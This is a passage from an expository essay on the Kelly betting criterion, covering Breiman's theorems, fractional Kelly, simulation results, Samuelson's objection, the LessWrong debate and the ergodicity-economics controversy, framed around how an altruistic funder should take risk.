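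The formula can also call for very large stakes when a loss is unlikely. The investor Mohnish Pabrai considered a company whose shares he thought had an 80% chance of at least doubling within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of becoming worthless. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of his wealth, but he invested 10%. Ziemba thinks that is rather low, though he lists several good reasons to stay well below 97.5%, including other opportunities and the possibility that the probabilities were wrong.

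### Races and simultaneous bets

Suppose that runners A, B and C have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of winning a race. The track keeps nothing for itself and pays 3 dollars for each dollar staked on the winner. Kelly proved that a gambler should stake the whole bankroll in proportion to these chances, with 50% on A, 30% on B and 20% on C. The bankroll then grows by about 6.9% a round. Putting everything on A would give a higher average result, but the gambler would have only a 0.1% chance of lasting ten rounds.

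The payouts do not affect this split, as long as the track keeps nothing. If a runner with share a wins and pays α dollars per dollar staked, the bankroll is multiplied by aα, whose logarithm is ln a + ln α. The gambler controls only the first term, so higher payouts raise the growth rate without changing the best split. The gambler can stake the whole bankroll without risking losing all of it, because some money comes back whichever runner wins.

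The result changes if the track takes a cut and the gambler can hold money back. Suppose the track pays $2.70 instead of $3. Under Kelly's procedure for this case, the gambler keeps 77.1% in cash, stakes 21.4% on A and 1.4% on B, and bets nothing on C. The bet on B loses 19 cents on the dollar on average, but it pays if B wins and the much larger bet on A loses, so it works as insurance.

Bets that can all win together need a different calculation. If the gambler can bet on two independent 60% coins at once, the best stake is 19.2% on each, or 38.5% in total, and the growth rate nearly doubles to 3.9% a round. Staking almost the same total on a single coin would produce no growth. If the two coins always land the same way, they are really one bet, and the best total stake is 20%. A gambler who wrongly treats them as independent therefore stakes nearly twice the right amount.

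There is generally no formula for larger numbers of simultaneous bets. N bets have 2^N possible combinations of results, which limits direct calculation to about 24 bets on current hardware. Tepelyan and Lam found a method that handles hundreds, but it requires the bets to be independent.

### Breiman's theorems

Kelly had compared his gambler only with others who also stake fixed shares. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, the statistician Leo Breiman (1961) allowed rivals to change their stakes in response to earlier results. His gambler plays a game with finitely many outcomes, whose probabilities and payouts are known and fixed. The rounds are independent, winnings can be bet again, and money is divisible without limit.

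| What Breiman proved about the Kelly bettor | Further assumptions |
|---|---|
| As a target sum grows, no other strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it. For any target, a rival's expected lead is at most a fixed number of rounds. | The game is favorable, and the logarithms of the Kelly bettor's possible results do not fall on an evenly spaced grid. |
| The ratio of a rival's bankroll to the Kelly bettor's settles at a finite number, and the average of that number is at most 1. | None. The game may even be unfavorable. |
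| The Kelly bettor ends up infinitely many times richer than a rival whose shortfalls in expected logarithmic growth add up to infinity. | The rival never makes a bet that could lose everything at once. |
| As the number of rounds grows, the Kelly bettor's chance of reaching a target by the last round comes arbitrarily close to the best possible chance. | The game is an even-money bet on a coin biased in the bettor's favor. |

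The result about ratios is consistent with the enormous average wealth of the gambler who stakes everything. After ten rounds with the 60% coin, that gambler has a 0.6% chance of holding $1,024,000. The same ten wins would leave the Kelly bettor with $6,192, making the ratio about 165. In every other case the gambler has nothing and the ratio is zero, so the ratio averages exactly 1.

These guarantees become strong only after many bets. In the coin game, a full-Kelly bettor has about a 70% chance of being ahead of a half-Kelly bettor after 100 rounds. It takes roughly 1,000 rounds for that chance to reach 95%, which would be 1,000 years for a funder who made one such bet a year. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that even a very long horizon does not make the rule right for everyone.

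Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, proved that the Kelly rule remains optimal in the long run however market returns behave, even if they depend on one another or change over time. The investor must maximize the expected logarithm of wealth at each stage given everything known so far, which still requires the right probabilities.

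The Kelly rule depends on reinvestment. Kelly described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest the winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value, because his results add up from week to week rather than compounding.

The Kelly rule also isn't always the fastest way to reach a fixed sum. Breiman conjectured that a gambler with such a goal should use Kelly stakes until the bankroll passes some threshold, then bet just enough to reach the goal in one win. *How Not to Win a Million Dollars* (2011) disproved this with a game in which the best strategy takes at most 13/14 as many rounds as any such plan. This suggests that the best play near a finite goal can be complicated, though the difference in that game may be small.

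### Betting less than Kelly, and more

Many people who accept the theory bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake, called fractional Kelly, because growth falls slowly at first as the stake shrinks. For a small edge m and a return per dollar with variance v, staking a fraction f of the bankroll gives a growth rate of approximately mf − vf²/2, which is highest at f = m/v. Staking c times that amount gives 2c − c² of the maximum growth, so half Kelly gives 75% of it and double Kelly gives none.

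Staking one and a half times the Kelly amount also keeps 75%, but at much greater risk. Ziemba gives figures for a blackjack player who wins 51% of even-money bets, for whom the Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll:

| Stake, as a multiple of Kelly | Growth, as a share of the maximum | Chance of doubling the bankroll before halving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% |
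| 1.5 | 75% | 56% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |

Betting less than the Kelly stake reduces both growth and risk. Betting more reduces growth and increases risk, so within this theory there is no reason to do it. A gambler maximizing average wealth would still bet more, because average wealth keeps rising until the stake reaches 100%.

Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025) show in *Optimal Betting* that every fractional Kelly stake gives the fastest growth possible for some limit on fluctuations in growth. Their example is a coin that wins 75% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 50%. Cutting the stake to 20% lowers the growth rate from 13% to 8% a round, but it also lowers the variance from 0.22 to 0.03. With the 60% coin, the chance of being behind after 100 rounds is about 18% at full Kelly and 6% at half Kelly.

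The 2c − c² approximation is less accurate for long shots. With the bet that pays twentyfold, half Kelly keeps 80% of the growth, and double Kelly still keeps almost half. Growth falls to zero only at a stake of about 13%, or 2.4 times Kelly. Staking too much on such a bet is therefore somewhat less harmful, provided that the 10% chance of winning is right. Another common reason to bet less than the formula says is that the estimated odds may be wrong.

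Advocates of the rule often bet well below it. When Ziemba and a colleague traded on a seasonal pattern in stock prices in the 1980s, they calculated a Kelly stake of nearly 75% of their wealth but bet a quarter of that stake because of transaction costs, margin requirements and other uncertainties.

### How full Kelly performs in simulations

Ziemba has compiled the rule's good and bad properties with Leonard MacLean and Edward Thorp, the mathematician who first used it at blackjack. Among the good ones, Ziemba lists the fastest long-run growth, the shortest expected time to reach a large goal and the highest median wealth. A Kelly bettor who does not borrow also never goes bankrupt, at least if money is divisible, because the rule never stakes everything on a bet that could lose. The calculation is also simple to repeat, since a bettor with logarithmic utility can maximize expected utility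 in each round without planning for later ones.

The rule's bad properties mostly concern the short run, which can last a long time. Stakes can be very large, and an investor who follows the rule tends to hold a few big positions. Ziemba (2013), in *Response to Paul A Samuelson letters and papers*, warns of a "violent wealth path" with many losing months. The rule does not guarantee that a bettor will even break even, however good the bets are and however long the bettor plays.

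In 1986, Ziemba and Donald Hausch tested this with simulated bettors who started with $1,000 and made 700 independent bets. Every bet had an edge of 14%. The odds ranged from even money, with a 57% chance of winning, to 5 to 1, with a 19% chance, and the Kelly stakes ranged from 14% of the bankroll down to 2.8%. Over 1,000 runs, the median final bankroll was $17,269 for full Kelly and $8,043 for half Kelly. Full Kelly multiplied the money more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, and half Kelly in one. But 13% of the full-Kelly runs failed to make a profit, compared with about 5% for half Kelly, and the worst full-Kelly run ended with $18.

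MacLean, Thorp, Yonggan Zhao and Ziemba later repeated the experiment with 2,000 runs and more stake sizes. Ziemba reports the results:

| Stake | Worst result | Average result | Runs without a profit | Runs that lost at least half | Runs above $10,000 | Runs above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | $4 | $524,195 | 12.4% | 7.3% | 58.8% | 24.0% |
| Three-quarters | $56 | $70,991 | 7.3% | 3.2% | 59.3% | 14.2% |
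| Half | $111 | $19,005 | 3.5% | 0.8% | 45.6% | 2.5% |
| Quarter | $513 | $4,339 | 2.2% | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Eighth | $587 | $2,072 | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A bettor who wanted to turn $1,000 into $10,000 would have done just as well staking three-quarters of the Kelly amount as the full amount, with less chance of a heavy loss. Staking the full amount mainly raised the chance of an enormous fortune. The average result for full Kelly is also a poor guide to what a bettor should expect, because about 30% of it comes from the single best run, which ended with $319 million.

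All these bettors knew the exact odds and could make 700 independent bets, so the runs show how much damage bad luck alone can do. A real bettor would face other dangers too.

Another simulation is closer to the problem of a foundation investing its endowment. Ziemba and MacLean describe an investor who divides $1,000 between American stocks, with an average return of 10.2% a year and a standard deviation of 20.3%, and safe government bills that pay 3.9%. The Kelly share in stocks is about (0.102 − 0.039)/0.203², or 1.53, so the investor should borrow an extra 53% and put 153% of the original money into stocks. They ran 3,000 simulations of 40 years each, with one decision a year.

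At about half Kelly, which needs no borrowing, the investor finished with an average of $31,000 and passed $10,000 in 76% of the runs. At slightly above full Kelly, the average was $183,000, but only 70% of the runs passed $10,000. At 1.57 times Kelly, the average rose to $896,000, but only 46% of the runs passed $10,000, and in the worst run the investor finished more than $100 million in debt. Even at 78% of Kelly, with modest borrowing, the worst run ended in debt. The formula assumes that the investor can keep adjusting the position as prices move, reducing it before losses wipe out the capital. An endowment that borrows to buy shares and reviews its position once a year does not have that protection.

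## Does a long horizon make the Kelly rule right for everyone?

The longer a Kelly bettor plays, the more likely that bettor is to end up ahead. Many people have concluded that anyone with enough time should follow the rule, whatever money is worth to them. The argument has four premises:

1. Each bet multiplies the bankroll, so the logarithm of final wealth is a sum of many independent terms.
2. By the law of large numbers, the average of those terms settles near its expected value.
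3. The Kelly bettor has the highest expected value per round, and so almost surely ends up richer than anyone who stakes a different fixed share.
4. Everyone prefers more money to less.

Therefore, the argument concludes, everyone with a long enough horizon should bet Kelly.

The first three premises are true of repeated independent bets, and Breiman proved stronger versions of the third. The fourth is harmless. But "almost surely" leaves out a few cases, and the conclusion follows only if a bettor may ignore them no matter how much money is at stake.

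### Samuelson's reply

Paul Samuelson pointed out that missing step in 1971, in a paper later reprinted as *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (2011). He granted that the Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to finish with more wealth and more utility than a rival. It does not follow that the Kelly rule gives the highest expected utility over any number of rounds, or even comes close, because the rare results in which the rival wins can carry enough utility to outweigh all the others.

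In his 1979 paper, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson conceded that the Kelly bettor would beat him "with odds that go to one", but he still preferred to bet according to his own taste for risk.

An earlier Samuelson paper, *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), shows that being almost sure of coming out ahead means little. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. Whatever each game costs, someone who plays often enough is almost certain to end up ahead by any amount named in advance. But if the prize starts at $2 and each game costs $100, this takes something like 2^100 games.

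### The best share for each curvature

The 60% even-money coin shows how far the Kelly rule can be from the best bet. Suppose the bettor's utility for final wealth W is W^(1−η)/(1−η), the same formula that described falling returns to research. Wealth is a product of independent factors, so the expected value of W^(1−η) after N rounds is the one-round value raised to the power N. The share that is best for one round is therefore best for any number of rounds. Setting the slope of one-round expected utility to zero gives

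p(1 + f)^(−η) = q(1 − f)^(−η)

With k = (p/q)^(1/η), this becomes (1 + f)/(1 − f) = k, so the best share is

f = (k − 1)/(k + 1)

The formula does not depend on the number of rounds. The table applies the formula to a bettor who starts with $1,000 and plays 100 rounds. A strategy's "worth" is the guaranteed amount the bettor would value equally.

| Curvature (η) | Best share | Median result at that share | Worth of 100 rounds at that share | Worth of 100 rounds at the Kelly share |
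|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0 | $83 billion | $50,500 |
| 0.5 | 38% | $1,110 | $50,500 | $19,800 |
| 1 | 20% | $7,500 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| 2 | 10% | $4,500 | $2,760 | $1,000 |

A longer game widens the gap. After 1,000 rounds, a Kelly bettor has a 99.9% chance of being richer than the bettor who stakes 38%, yet someone with η = 0.5 would value the Kelly strategy at less than a ten-thousandth of the value of staking 38%. For someone with η = 2, Kelly betting on this coin is worth exactly as much as not betting, however long the game lasts.

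Samuelson made the same point in letters to Ziemba, using three investors, Tom, Dick and Harriet, with curvatures of 0.5, 1 and 2. They can hold cash or a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its value. Tom should put everything into the stock, Dick half and Harriet two ninths. If Tom or Harriet copies Dick, the loss is equivalent to 10% of their wealth in every round. This loss compounds to 65% after ten rounds.

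For investments whose prices move continuously, the corresponding formula is

share in the risky asset = (expected return − safe return) / (η × variance)

Investors call this the Merton rule. It arose separately from the Kelly rule, in work on portfolios rather than gambling (Elm Wealth, 2017). The two rules give the same answer at η = 1. With the American stock figures used earlier, an investor following the Merton rule would hold 153% of wealth in stocks at η = 1, 76% at η = 2 and 306% at η = 0.5. The 306% holding is twice the Kelly amount, and at that level the typical investor's wealth grows no faster than cash.

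Merton and Samuelson (1974), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation*, also rejected choosing long-horizon investments using only the mean and variance of the logarithm of wealth. That shortcut relies on the logarithm of wealth tending toward a bell curve. The bell curve fits well near the middle, but expected utility can depend on the extremes, where it fits badly. For a Kelly bettor on the 60% coin, the approximation overstates average wealth by about 7% after 100 rounds and 90% after 1,000.

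### Growth as the goal

Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, defended Kelly's rule without denying Samuelson's mathematics. In passages that Ziemba quotes, he argued that if one investor almost surely overtakes another and stays ahead forever, it is fair to say that the first does better in the long run. He added that an investor with a finite life need not therefore copy the first investor.

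Samuelson's investors care about final wealth. Markowitz also pointed out that if they cared instead about the growth rate they achieved, and kept the same utility function for that rate as the game grew longer, the Kelly rule would be optimal in the limit. Each strategy's growth rate settles near a single number over a long game, so anyone who prefers a higher rate would pick the strategy with the highest number.

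Samuelson had already called such a criterion arbitrary. A donor who valued the growth rate itself would care less about doubling the final sum the longer the game lasted, even though twice the money would still pay for twice as many researchers. Doubling the final sum adds 0.69 percentage points per round to the growth rate over 100 rounds, but only 0.07 over 1,000.

Ziemba accepts Samuelson's objections as "theoretically correct" but thinks they barely weaken the case for the Kelly rule, since it was only meant to maximize logarithmic utility. He also dismisses every η below 1 as overbetting, because it brings more risk and less growth than Kelly. This is a fair warning to people who want growth, but it does not answer Tom, who would gladly accept a lower typical growth rate for a better chance of a fortune. Ziemba predicts that Tom will eventually go bankrupt. But Tom's typical growth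 rate is exactly zero, so his wealth would at some point fall below any given level and at another rise above it. He would go bankrupt only if he had to stop betting below some minimum.

Even people who want growth may have to wait longer for it on risky bets than on the 60% coin. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a paper in *Management Science*, gives business ventures and undiversified speculative investments as examples of such bets. To have a 95% chance of being ahead of a half-Kelly bettor, a full-Kelly bettor needs about 1,000 rounds on the coin and about 1,400 on the long shot that pays twentyfold.

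### Is Kelly only logarithmic utility?

The dispute resurfaced in 2021 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. A user called SimonM argued in *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* that people pay too much attention to the utility function and too little to repetition. In SimonM's view, most people don't know their utility function but do know they want to keep betting without being ruined.

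Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021) that repetition changes nothing for someone who values every dollar equally, because staking everything still gives the highest average payoff. A commenter on the post added that this average already includes the chance of losing everything, so subtracting more for the risk of ruin would be a mistake.

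In a comment on SimonM's post, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, justified the Kelly rule without using utility. After N rounds of betting a fraction f of wealth, the median of the logarithm of wealth is close to N × G(f), where G is the growth rate. Taking logarithms does not change which result is the median, so the Kelly rule gives the highest median wealth over many rounds. The same holds for any other fixed percentile, because luck moves the logarithm of wealth by an amount proportional to √N, which becomes small relative to N × G(f) as N grows.

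The best stake for a percentile far from the median converges slowly to the Kelly stake. A bettor who knew that W of N tosses would win should stake 2W/N − 1 each time. In 100 tosses, the median is 60 wins, which gives the Kelly stake of 20%. The fifth percentile is 52 wins, so someone who wants the best result at that percentile should stake 4%. At the 95th percentile, with 68 wins, the stake is 36%. Even after 10,000 tosses, the stakes for these two percentiles still differ, at about 18% and 22%.

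Demski mainly objected that the median is a poor thing to maximize because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of results are. Maximizing a low percentile guards against some disasters but ignores how good the best results are. Demski thought people find Kelly appealing because it looks sensible compared with staking everything, and that this appeal is evidence that their utility is roughly logarithmic.

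Demski did think one argument was independent of logarithmic utility, SimonM's claim that no other strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time. As stated, this is false for short games. In a single toss of the 60% coin, someone who stakes 21% beats the Kelly bettor 60% of the time. The claim is based on a theorem by Robert Bell and Thomas Cover, which assumes that the players can first exchange their starting money for a fair gamble. In any case, a donor has little reason to care about being richer than other donors.

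A better case for Kelly assumes that extra money eventually stops being useful. *Why Bet Kelly?*, a later LessWrong post, describes a donor whose money saves lives in proportion to its amount up to a ceiling, and saves no more beyond that. If many favorable bets still lie ahead, the value of money today is roughly logarithmic. This is because extra money now mostly helps the donor reach the ceiling sooner, and each doubling brings it closer by about the same number of rounds. Another post, also called *Why bet Kelly?*, defends the rule over long horizons for anyone whose utility does not depend mainly on events of negligible probability.

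This case also has limits. The economist Jan Mossin showed in 1968 that power functions such as those in the table keep the same shape however many bets remain, so repetition does not turn them into logarithms. For bounded utilities, Samuelson found that no fixed share is exactly optimal. The best plan usually takes more risk than Kelly when the bettor is poor and less when the bettor is rich, and many fixed shares near Kelly do equally well in the limit of many bets. A donor whose utility has a ceiling therefore has reason to bet roughly the Kelly share for a while and then bet less, but need not use the exact Kelly share.

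### The runs of luck that decide the bet

Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, worked out which results decide the choice when the horizon is long. (This Samuelson is Larry, an economist at Yale.) On the 60% coin, the chance that a fraction x of the tosses wins shrinks roughly as e^(−N × I(x)), where I(x) measures how far x is from 60%. The utility of such a run grows or shrinks exponentially too. Its contribution to expected utility is therefore about

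e^(N × [(1 − η) × r(f, x) − I(x)])

where r(f, x) is the growth rate at stake f when a fraction x of the tosses wins. As N grows, the run with the largest exponent outweighs all the others together.

When η is below 1, expected utility depends mostly on luckier-than-average runs, because great wealth adds enough utility to make up for its rarity. When η is above 1, it depends mostly on unlucky runs, because utility can fall without limit as wealth approaches zero. Eden and colleagues describe the first kind of bettor as driven by hope and the second as driven by fear. Expected utility depends mostly on the typical run only when η = 1.

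In each case, the best portfolio is the Kelly portfolio for a distorted distribution. At η = 0.5, the bettor should bet as a Kelly bettor would if the coin won 69% of the time, which gives the stake of 38%. At η = 2, the distorted chance is 55%, which gives a stake of 10%. The bettor knows that the true chance is 60%, and the distortion comes entirely from how much utility is at stake in the unusual runs.

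The η = 0.5 bettor bases the stake on runs in which at least 69% of the tosses win, whether the game lasts 100 rounds or 1,000. The chance of such a run is about 4% over 100 rounds and about one in a billion over 1,000. Eden and colleagues leave open whether it is rational to maximize expected utility over such horizons.

Some people both fear ruin and hope for great wealth. Eden and colleagues consider an investor with utility w − 1/w, who can hold cash that loses 3% a round or a stock that gains 10% with a 95% chance and loses 80% otherwise. This investor would hold only the stock if they didn't fear ruin, but because they do, the best fixed share in the stock is 87%. Over a long horizon, they can do better by dividing the money at the start between a bold fund and a cautious one and never moving money between them. The bold fund holds the Kelly portfolio for an optimistic distortion, and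 the cautious fund holds the one for a pessimistic distortion.

Aiming for a target growth rate leads to the same family of bets. In *A resource theory of gambling*, Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) found that a gambler with a finite number of bets has the best chance of reaching a chosen rate of return by betting as someone with a particular constant η would, apart from corrections that matter less as the number of bets grows. A funder who sets such a target has therefore chosen an attitude to risk, even without a view about utility.

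### What an altruist should do

An altruist with η below 1 has a consistent reason to bet more than Kelly, and a long horizon does not remove it. At η = 0.38, close to Open Philanthropy's figure for GiveWell's charities, the best stake on the 60% coin is 49% of the bankroll. Betting that much, the median bettor would turn $1,000 into about $53 over 100 rounds. The altruist accepts this because lucky runs would fund so much.

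That reasoning depends on η staying the same at every level of wealth. Over 20 rounds, the run that matters most to someone with η = 0.5 has about 14 wins instead of the expected 12. Such a run multiplies the money about fivefold, and the chance of winning at least 14 rounds is one in four. A donor can sensibly ask what five times as much money would achieve. Over 1,000 rounds, the run that matters most turns $1,000 into about 10^36 dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. No cause could use that much money at anything like the same rate of return, so the bold stake stops being justified long before then. For this altruist, a long horizon is a reason to move back toward Kelly because good uses for the money run out. The Kelly bettor's near certainty of finishing ahead does not strengthen that reason.

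An altruist with η above 1, perhaps because a field has very few people worth hiring, should bet less than Kelly at every horizon. The results that justify this caution need not be disasters. At η = 2, the run that matters most over 1,000 rounds has about 550 wins instead of 600. That run still multiplies the starting money about 165 times at the 10% stake, but it would leave the bettor with less at the full Kelly stake.

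## Does ergodicity economics give a separate reason to maximize growth?

So far, how boldly a funder should bet has depended on the curvature, η. Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, has argued for nearly 20 years that it should depend instead on how the result of one bet feeds into the next. Peters and his collaborators call their theory ergodicity economics. If they are right, anyone whose wealth compounds should maximize its growth rate, regardless of how they value money, and Samuelson's objection to the Kelly rule fails.

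### One coin, two averages

Peters's standard example is a repeated bet on a fair coin. The player stakes all their wealth in every round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails.

Average wealth across many players grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, or 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going will see about as many tails as heads, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

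*The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics* (Collins 2024), a conference talk, describes a simulation of 10,000 players who each started with $100 and tossed the coin 100 times. The average player finished with $22,303 and the median player with 52 cents, and 86% lost money. In theory the average should be about $13,150, but the simulated average was higher because one extremely lucky player ended up with 53% of all the money.

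The ensemble average is the average across players at one moment, and the time average is the average for one player over a long time. A quantity is ergodic if the two are equal. Dollar changes in wealth are not ergodic here, because their average across players grows by 5% a round, while a single player's average change shrinks toward zero over time. The change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, because both averages are −0.053 a round.

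A player who could choose how much wealth to bet on the coin would do better. The growth rate is highest when the player bets 25% of their wealth, which is the Kelly stake.

| Share of wealth exposed | Long-run growth per round | Median after 100 rounds, from $100 | Average after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Kelly) | +0.6% | $186 | $346 |
| 50% | 0% | $100 | $1,181 |
| 100% (Peters's coin) | −5.1% | $0.52 | $13,150 |

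Peters's coin is therefore a good bet, but its stake is four times the Kelly stake. If the only choice is all or nothing, a Kelly bettor and Peters would both refuse it.

### What the theory claims

Peters made the case in a 2019 article, *The ergodicity problem in economics*, and at greater length in *An Introduction to Ergodicity Economics*, a 2025 textbook he wrote with Alexander Adamou. The Santa Fe Institute, where Peters is a professor, calls it the first textbook in the field.

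Ergodicity economics makes a claim about how to choose and a claim about economics, which is that expected utility theory wrongly assumes ergodicity. Expected utility theory averages over all possible outcomes, though only one will happen. Peters thinks this average is meaningful only if many people pool their results or if it matches what one person experiences over time, and that economists use it without checking either condition.

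Ergodicity economics claims that the way wealth changes, which it calls the dynamics of wealth, determines what a person should maximize, rather than personal taste. Peters wrote in the 2019 article, "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are."

*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018, revised September 2026) turns this into a procedure. A person should pick the option that, given enough time, is almost certain to leave them richer than any alternative would. To find it, they look for a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic, which Peters and Adamou call the ergodicity transformation, and choose the option that raises this function fastest on average.

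If wealth changes multiplicatively, by percentages, the function is the logarithm, and the person should bet Kelly. If wealth changes additively, by fixed sums, the function is wealth itself, and the person should maximize expected money. If the square root of wealth changes by fixed steps, the person should behave like someone with η = 0.5. Peters and Adamou show that nearly any smooth utility function is the right one for some kind of dynamics.

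Collins also simulated an additive version of the coin, in which heads adds $50 and tails takes $40 however much the player has. The average gain is $5 a round, both across players and over time. After 100 rounds the median player had $600, and 87% had made money. Under the theory, even a player who starts with $100 should take this bet. But more than half of the simulated players fell below zero at some point, so the advice applies only to someone who can keep betting while in debt. Kelly's gambler, who had a dollar a week to bet, also faced additive changes.

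In some cases no utility function reproduces the advice of ergodicity economics. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) considers payments whose size is known but whose timing is not. For example, a repeated payment of $100 might take either one year or three to arrive, with equal chances. The two possible rates are $100 and $33 a year, which average $67. But over many payments the wait averages two years, so the person receives $50 a year. No utility function of wealth can make the two kinds of average agree, so maximizing growth over time is a separate rule here.

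### Does expected utility theory assume ergodicity?

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility theory assumes nothing about time. People can use it for a single choice they will never face again, weighing each possible result by its probability. Nobody has to receive the weighted average, just as nobody can roll a 3.5, the average for a die. The classic arguments for the theory, by Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage, do not involve averages over people or time.

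Peters's coin is an argument against maximizing expected money, which is only one version of expected utility theory. Anyone whose relative risk aversion (η) is 0.5 or more would refuse the bet, because they would lose more utility on tails than they would gain on heads.

Peters and Adamou still think expected utility theory fails by its own standard, because "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". Given enough time, someone who maximizes the expected value of any function other than the ergodicity transformation will almost surely end up with less utility than someone who maximizes growth. Samuelson rejected this argument.

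Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which maximizing growth looks absurd. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving less than half a cent. Process B has a 1 in 10,000 chance each round of dividing wealth by 10^200,000, and otherwise multiplies it by 10. B gives a better than 99.9% chance of $10 million. Yet A has the higher growth rate, because it loses three powers of ten a round, while B's rare disaster brings its average loss to about 19.

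A defender can answer that Peters and Adamou's rule applies only over periods long enough for luck to even out. The disaster in B strikes about once in 10,000 rounds, so three rounds are far too few. Over millions of rounds, B would leave the player poorer than A would. But Doctor and colleagues point out that one can rebuild the example for any finite number of rounds by making the disaster rarer and more severe. A person choosing for a lifetime, or a foundation choosing for 30 years, would need to know how long is long enough, and the theory provides no general answer.

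The example counts equally against logarithmic utility, which also favors A. Under logarithmic utility, falling from one cent to a hundredth of a cent is as bad as falling from $1 million to $10,000. No funder should care about the first fall, since a cent already buys nothing.

### A new justification for an old rule

In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximization with "a new metaphysical justification". They also argue that any general theory of choice under uncertainty needs psychology, which Peters hopes to do without.

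Eleven supporters of the theory (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, 2023) responded in their *Reply* that Ford and Kay have misread it as applying only after so much time that no uncertainty remains. They concede that its results would be trivial if that were so, but maintain that uncertainty is still large where the theory applies and that its predictions differ from those of expected utility theory. Ford and Kay answered in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* that their criticism "remains unanswered".

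The two sides seem to be talking partly about different quantities, the growth rate and final wealth. On Peters's coin, a player's growth rate becomes more predictable as the rounds go on, while final wealth becomes less predictable. The growth rate's standard deviation falls from about 4.6 percentage points a round after 100 rounds to 0.46 after 10,000. For final wealth, one standard deviation on either side of the median runs from half a cent to $50 after 100 rounds, and covers about 40 powers of ten after 10,000. So Hulme and colleagues are right that a lot of uncertainty remains. Ranking options by their long-run growth rate ignores that uncertainty, but anyone who plans to spend the money has to take it into account.

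Some defenders of ergodicity economics accept that it conflicts with expected utility theory and think this is an advantage. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* proposes giving up independence, one of the principles behind expected utility, and argues that people can do so without becoming irrational or exploitable. Independence means that if someone prefers one lottery to another, replacing the same fraction of each with a third lottery should not reverse the preference. Even if the post is right, that is not enough to justify ergodicity economics, because several other theories of choice also drop independence and recommend different bets.

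### Can the theory be tested?

The economist Alexis Akira Toda makes a harsher criticism in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (2023), arguing that the theory makes too few testable predictions to count as science. It does make one for an investor dividing money between a risky and a safe asset, but that prediction is just the Merton rule with η = 1. The prediction also looks doubtful as a description of real investors, because with the American stock figures used earlier, everyone would borrow money to hold 153% of their wealth in stocks.

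Toda then poses a problem that he doubts the theory can solve. A person lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an income, and must decide at each stage how much to spend and how to invest the rest. A doctoral student in economics could solve this with standard methods, given the person's utility function. A rule for maximizing the growth of wealth gives no guidance on how much to spend. Foundations have the same problem, because an endowment grows fastest if it never makes a grant.

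Another difficulty, Collins notes, is that there is no easy way to construct an ergodic quantity to maximize when additive and multiplicative bets occur together. Most real finances mix the two. For example, a foundation might earn a percentage return on its endowment while receiving a fixed gift from its founder every year.

Peters and Adamou reply to the general charge with a prediction that distinguishes their theory from its rivals. If someone's gains switch from additive to multiplicative, that person's apparent utility function should switch from linear to logarithmic. They say a person with fixed tastes should show the same η in both settings.

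### The Copenhagen experiments

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this prediction in Copenhagen. Their 18 subjects lay in a brain scanner on two days and started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. They first learned what each of several abstract images did by watching it change their wealth. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other it multiplied wealth by a fixed factor. The subjects then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles, each a coin toss between two images. The researchers hid the results during play and applied those of ten randomly drawn choices to the subjects' wealth at the end.

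They used these choices to estimate η, which was about 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day, close to the predicted 0 and 1. Every subject was more cautious on the multiplicative day. The researchers made no claim about how people manage their wealth outside the game.

Doctor and colleagues, who commented on an early version, offered another explanation. Multiplicative changes are harder to assess than additive ones, so the subjects may have been less sure of their odds on the multiplicative day. Many people avoid bets with unclear odds, which would look like a higher η. The researchers also kept final totals between zero and about $560, so the changes in wealth were never purely additive or multiplicative.

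Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), a second team that included Peters and one of the first experiment's researchers, tried to remove these problems in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. They registered their design and analysis in advance, showed players their wealth at all times, and applied every result immediately.

| | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
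|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per session | 312 | 160 |
| Wealth visible while choosing | No | Yes |
| Choices that affected the payout | 10 drawn at random | All |
| Estimated η, additive session | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Estimated η, multiplicative session | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| People whose η rose | All | All |

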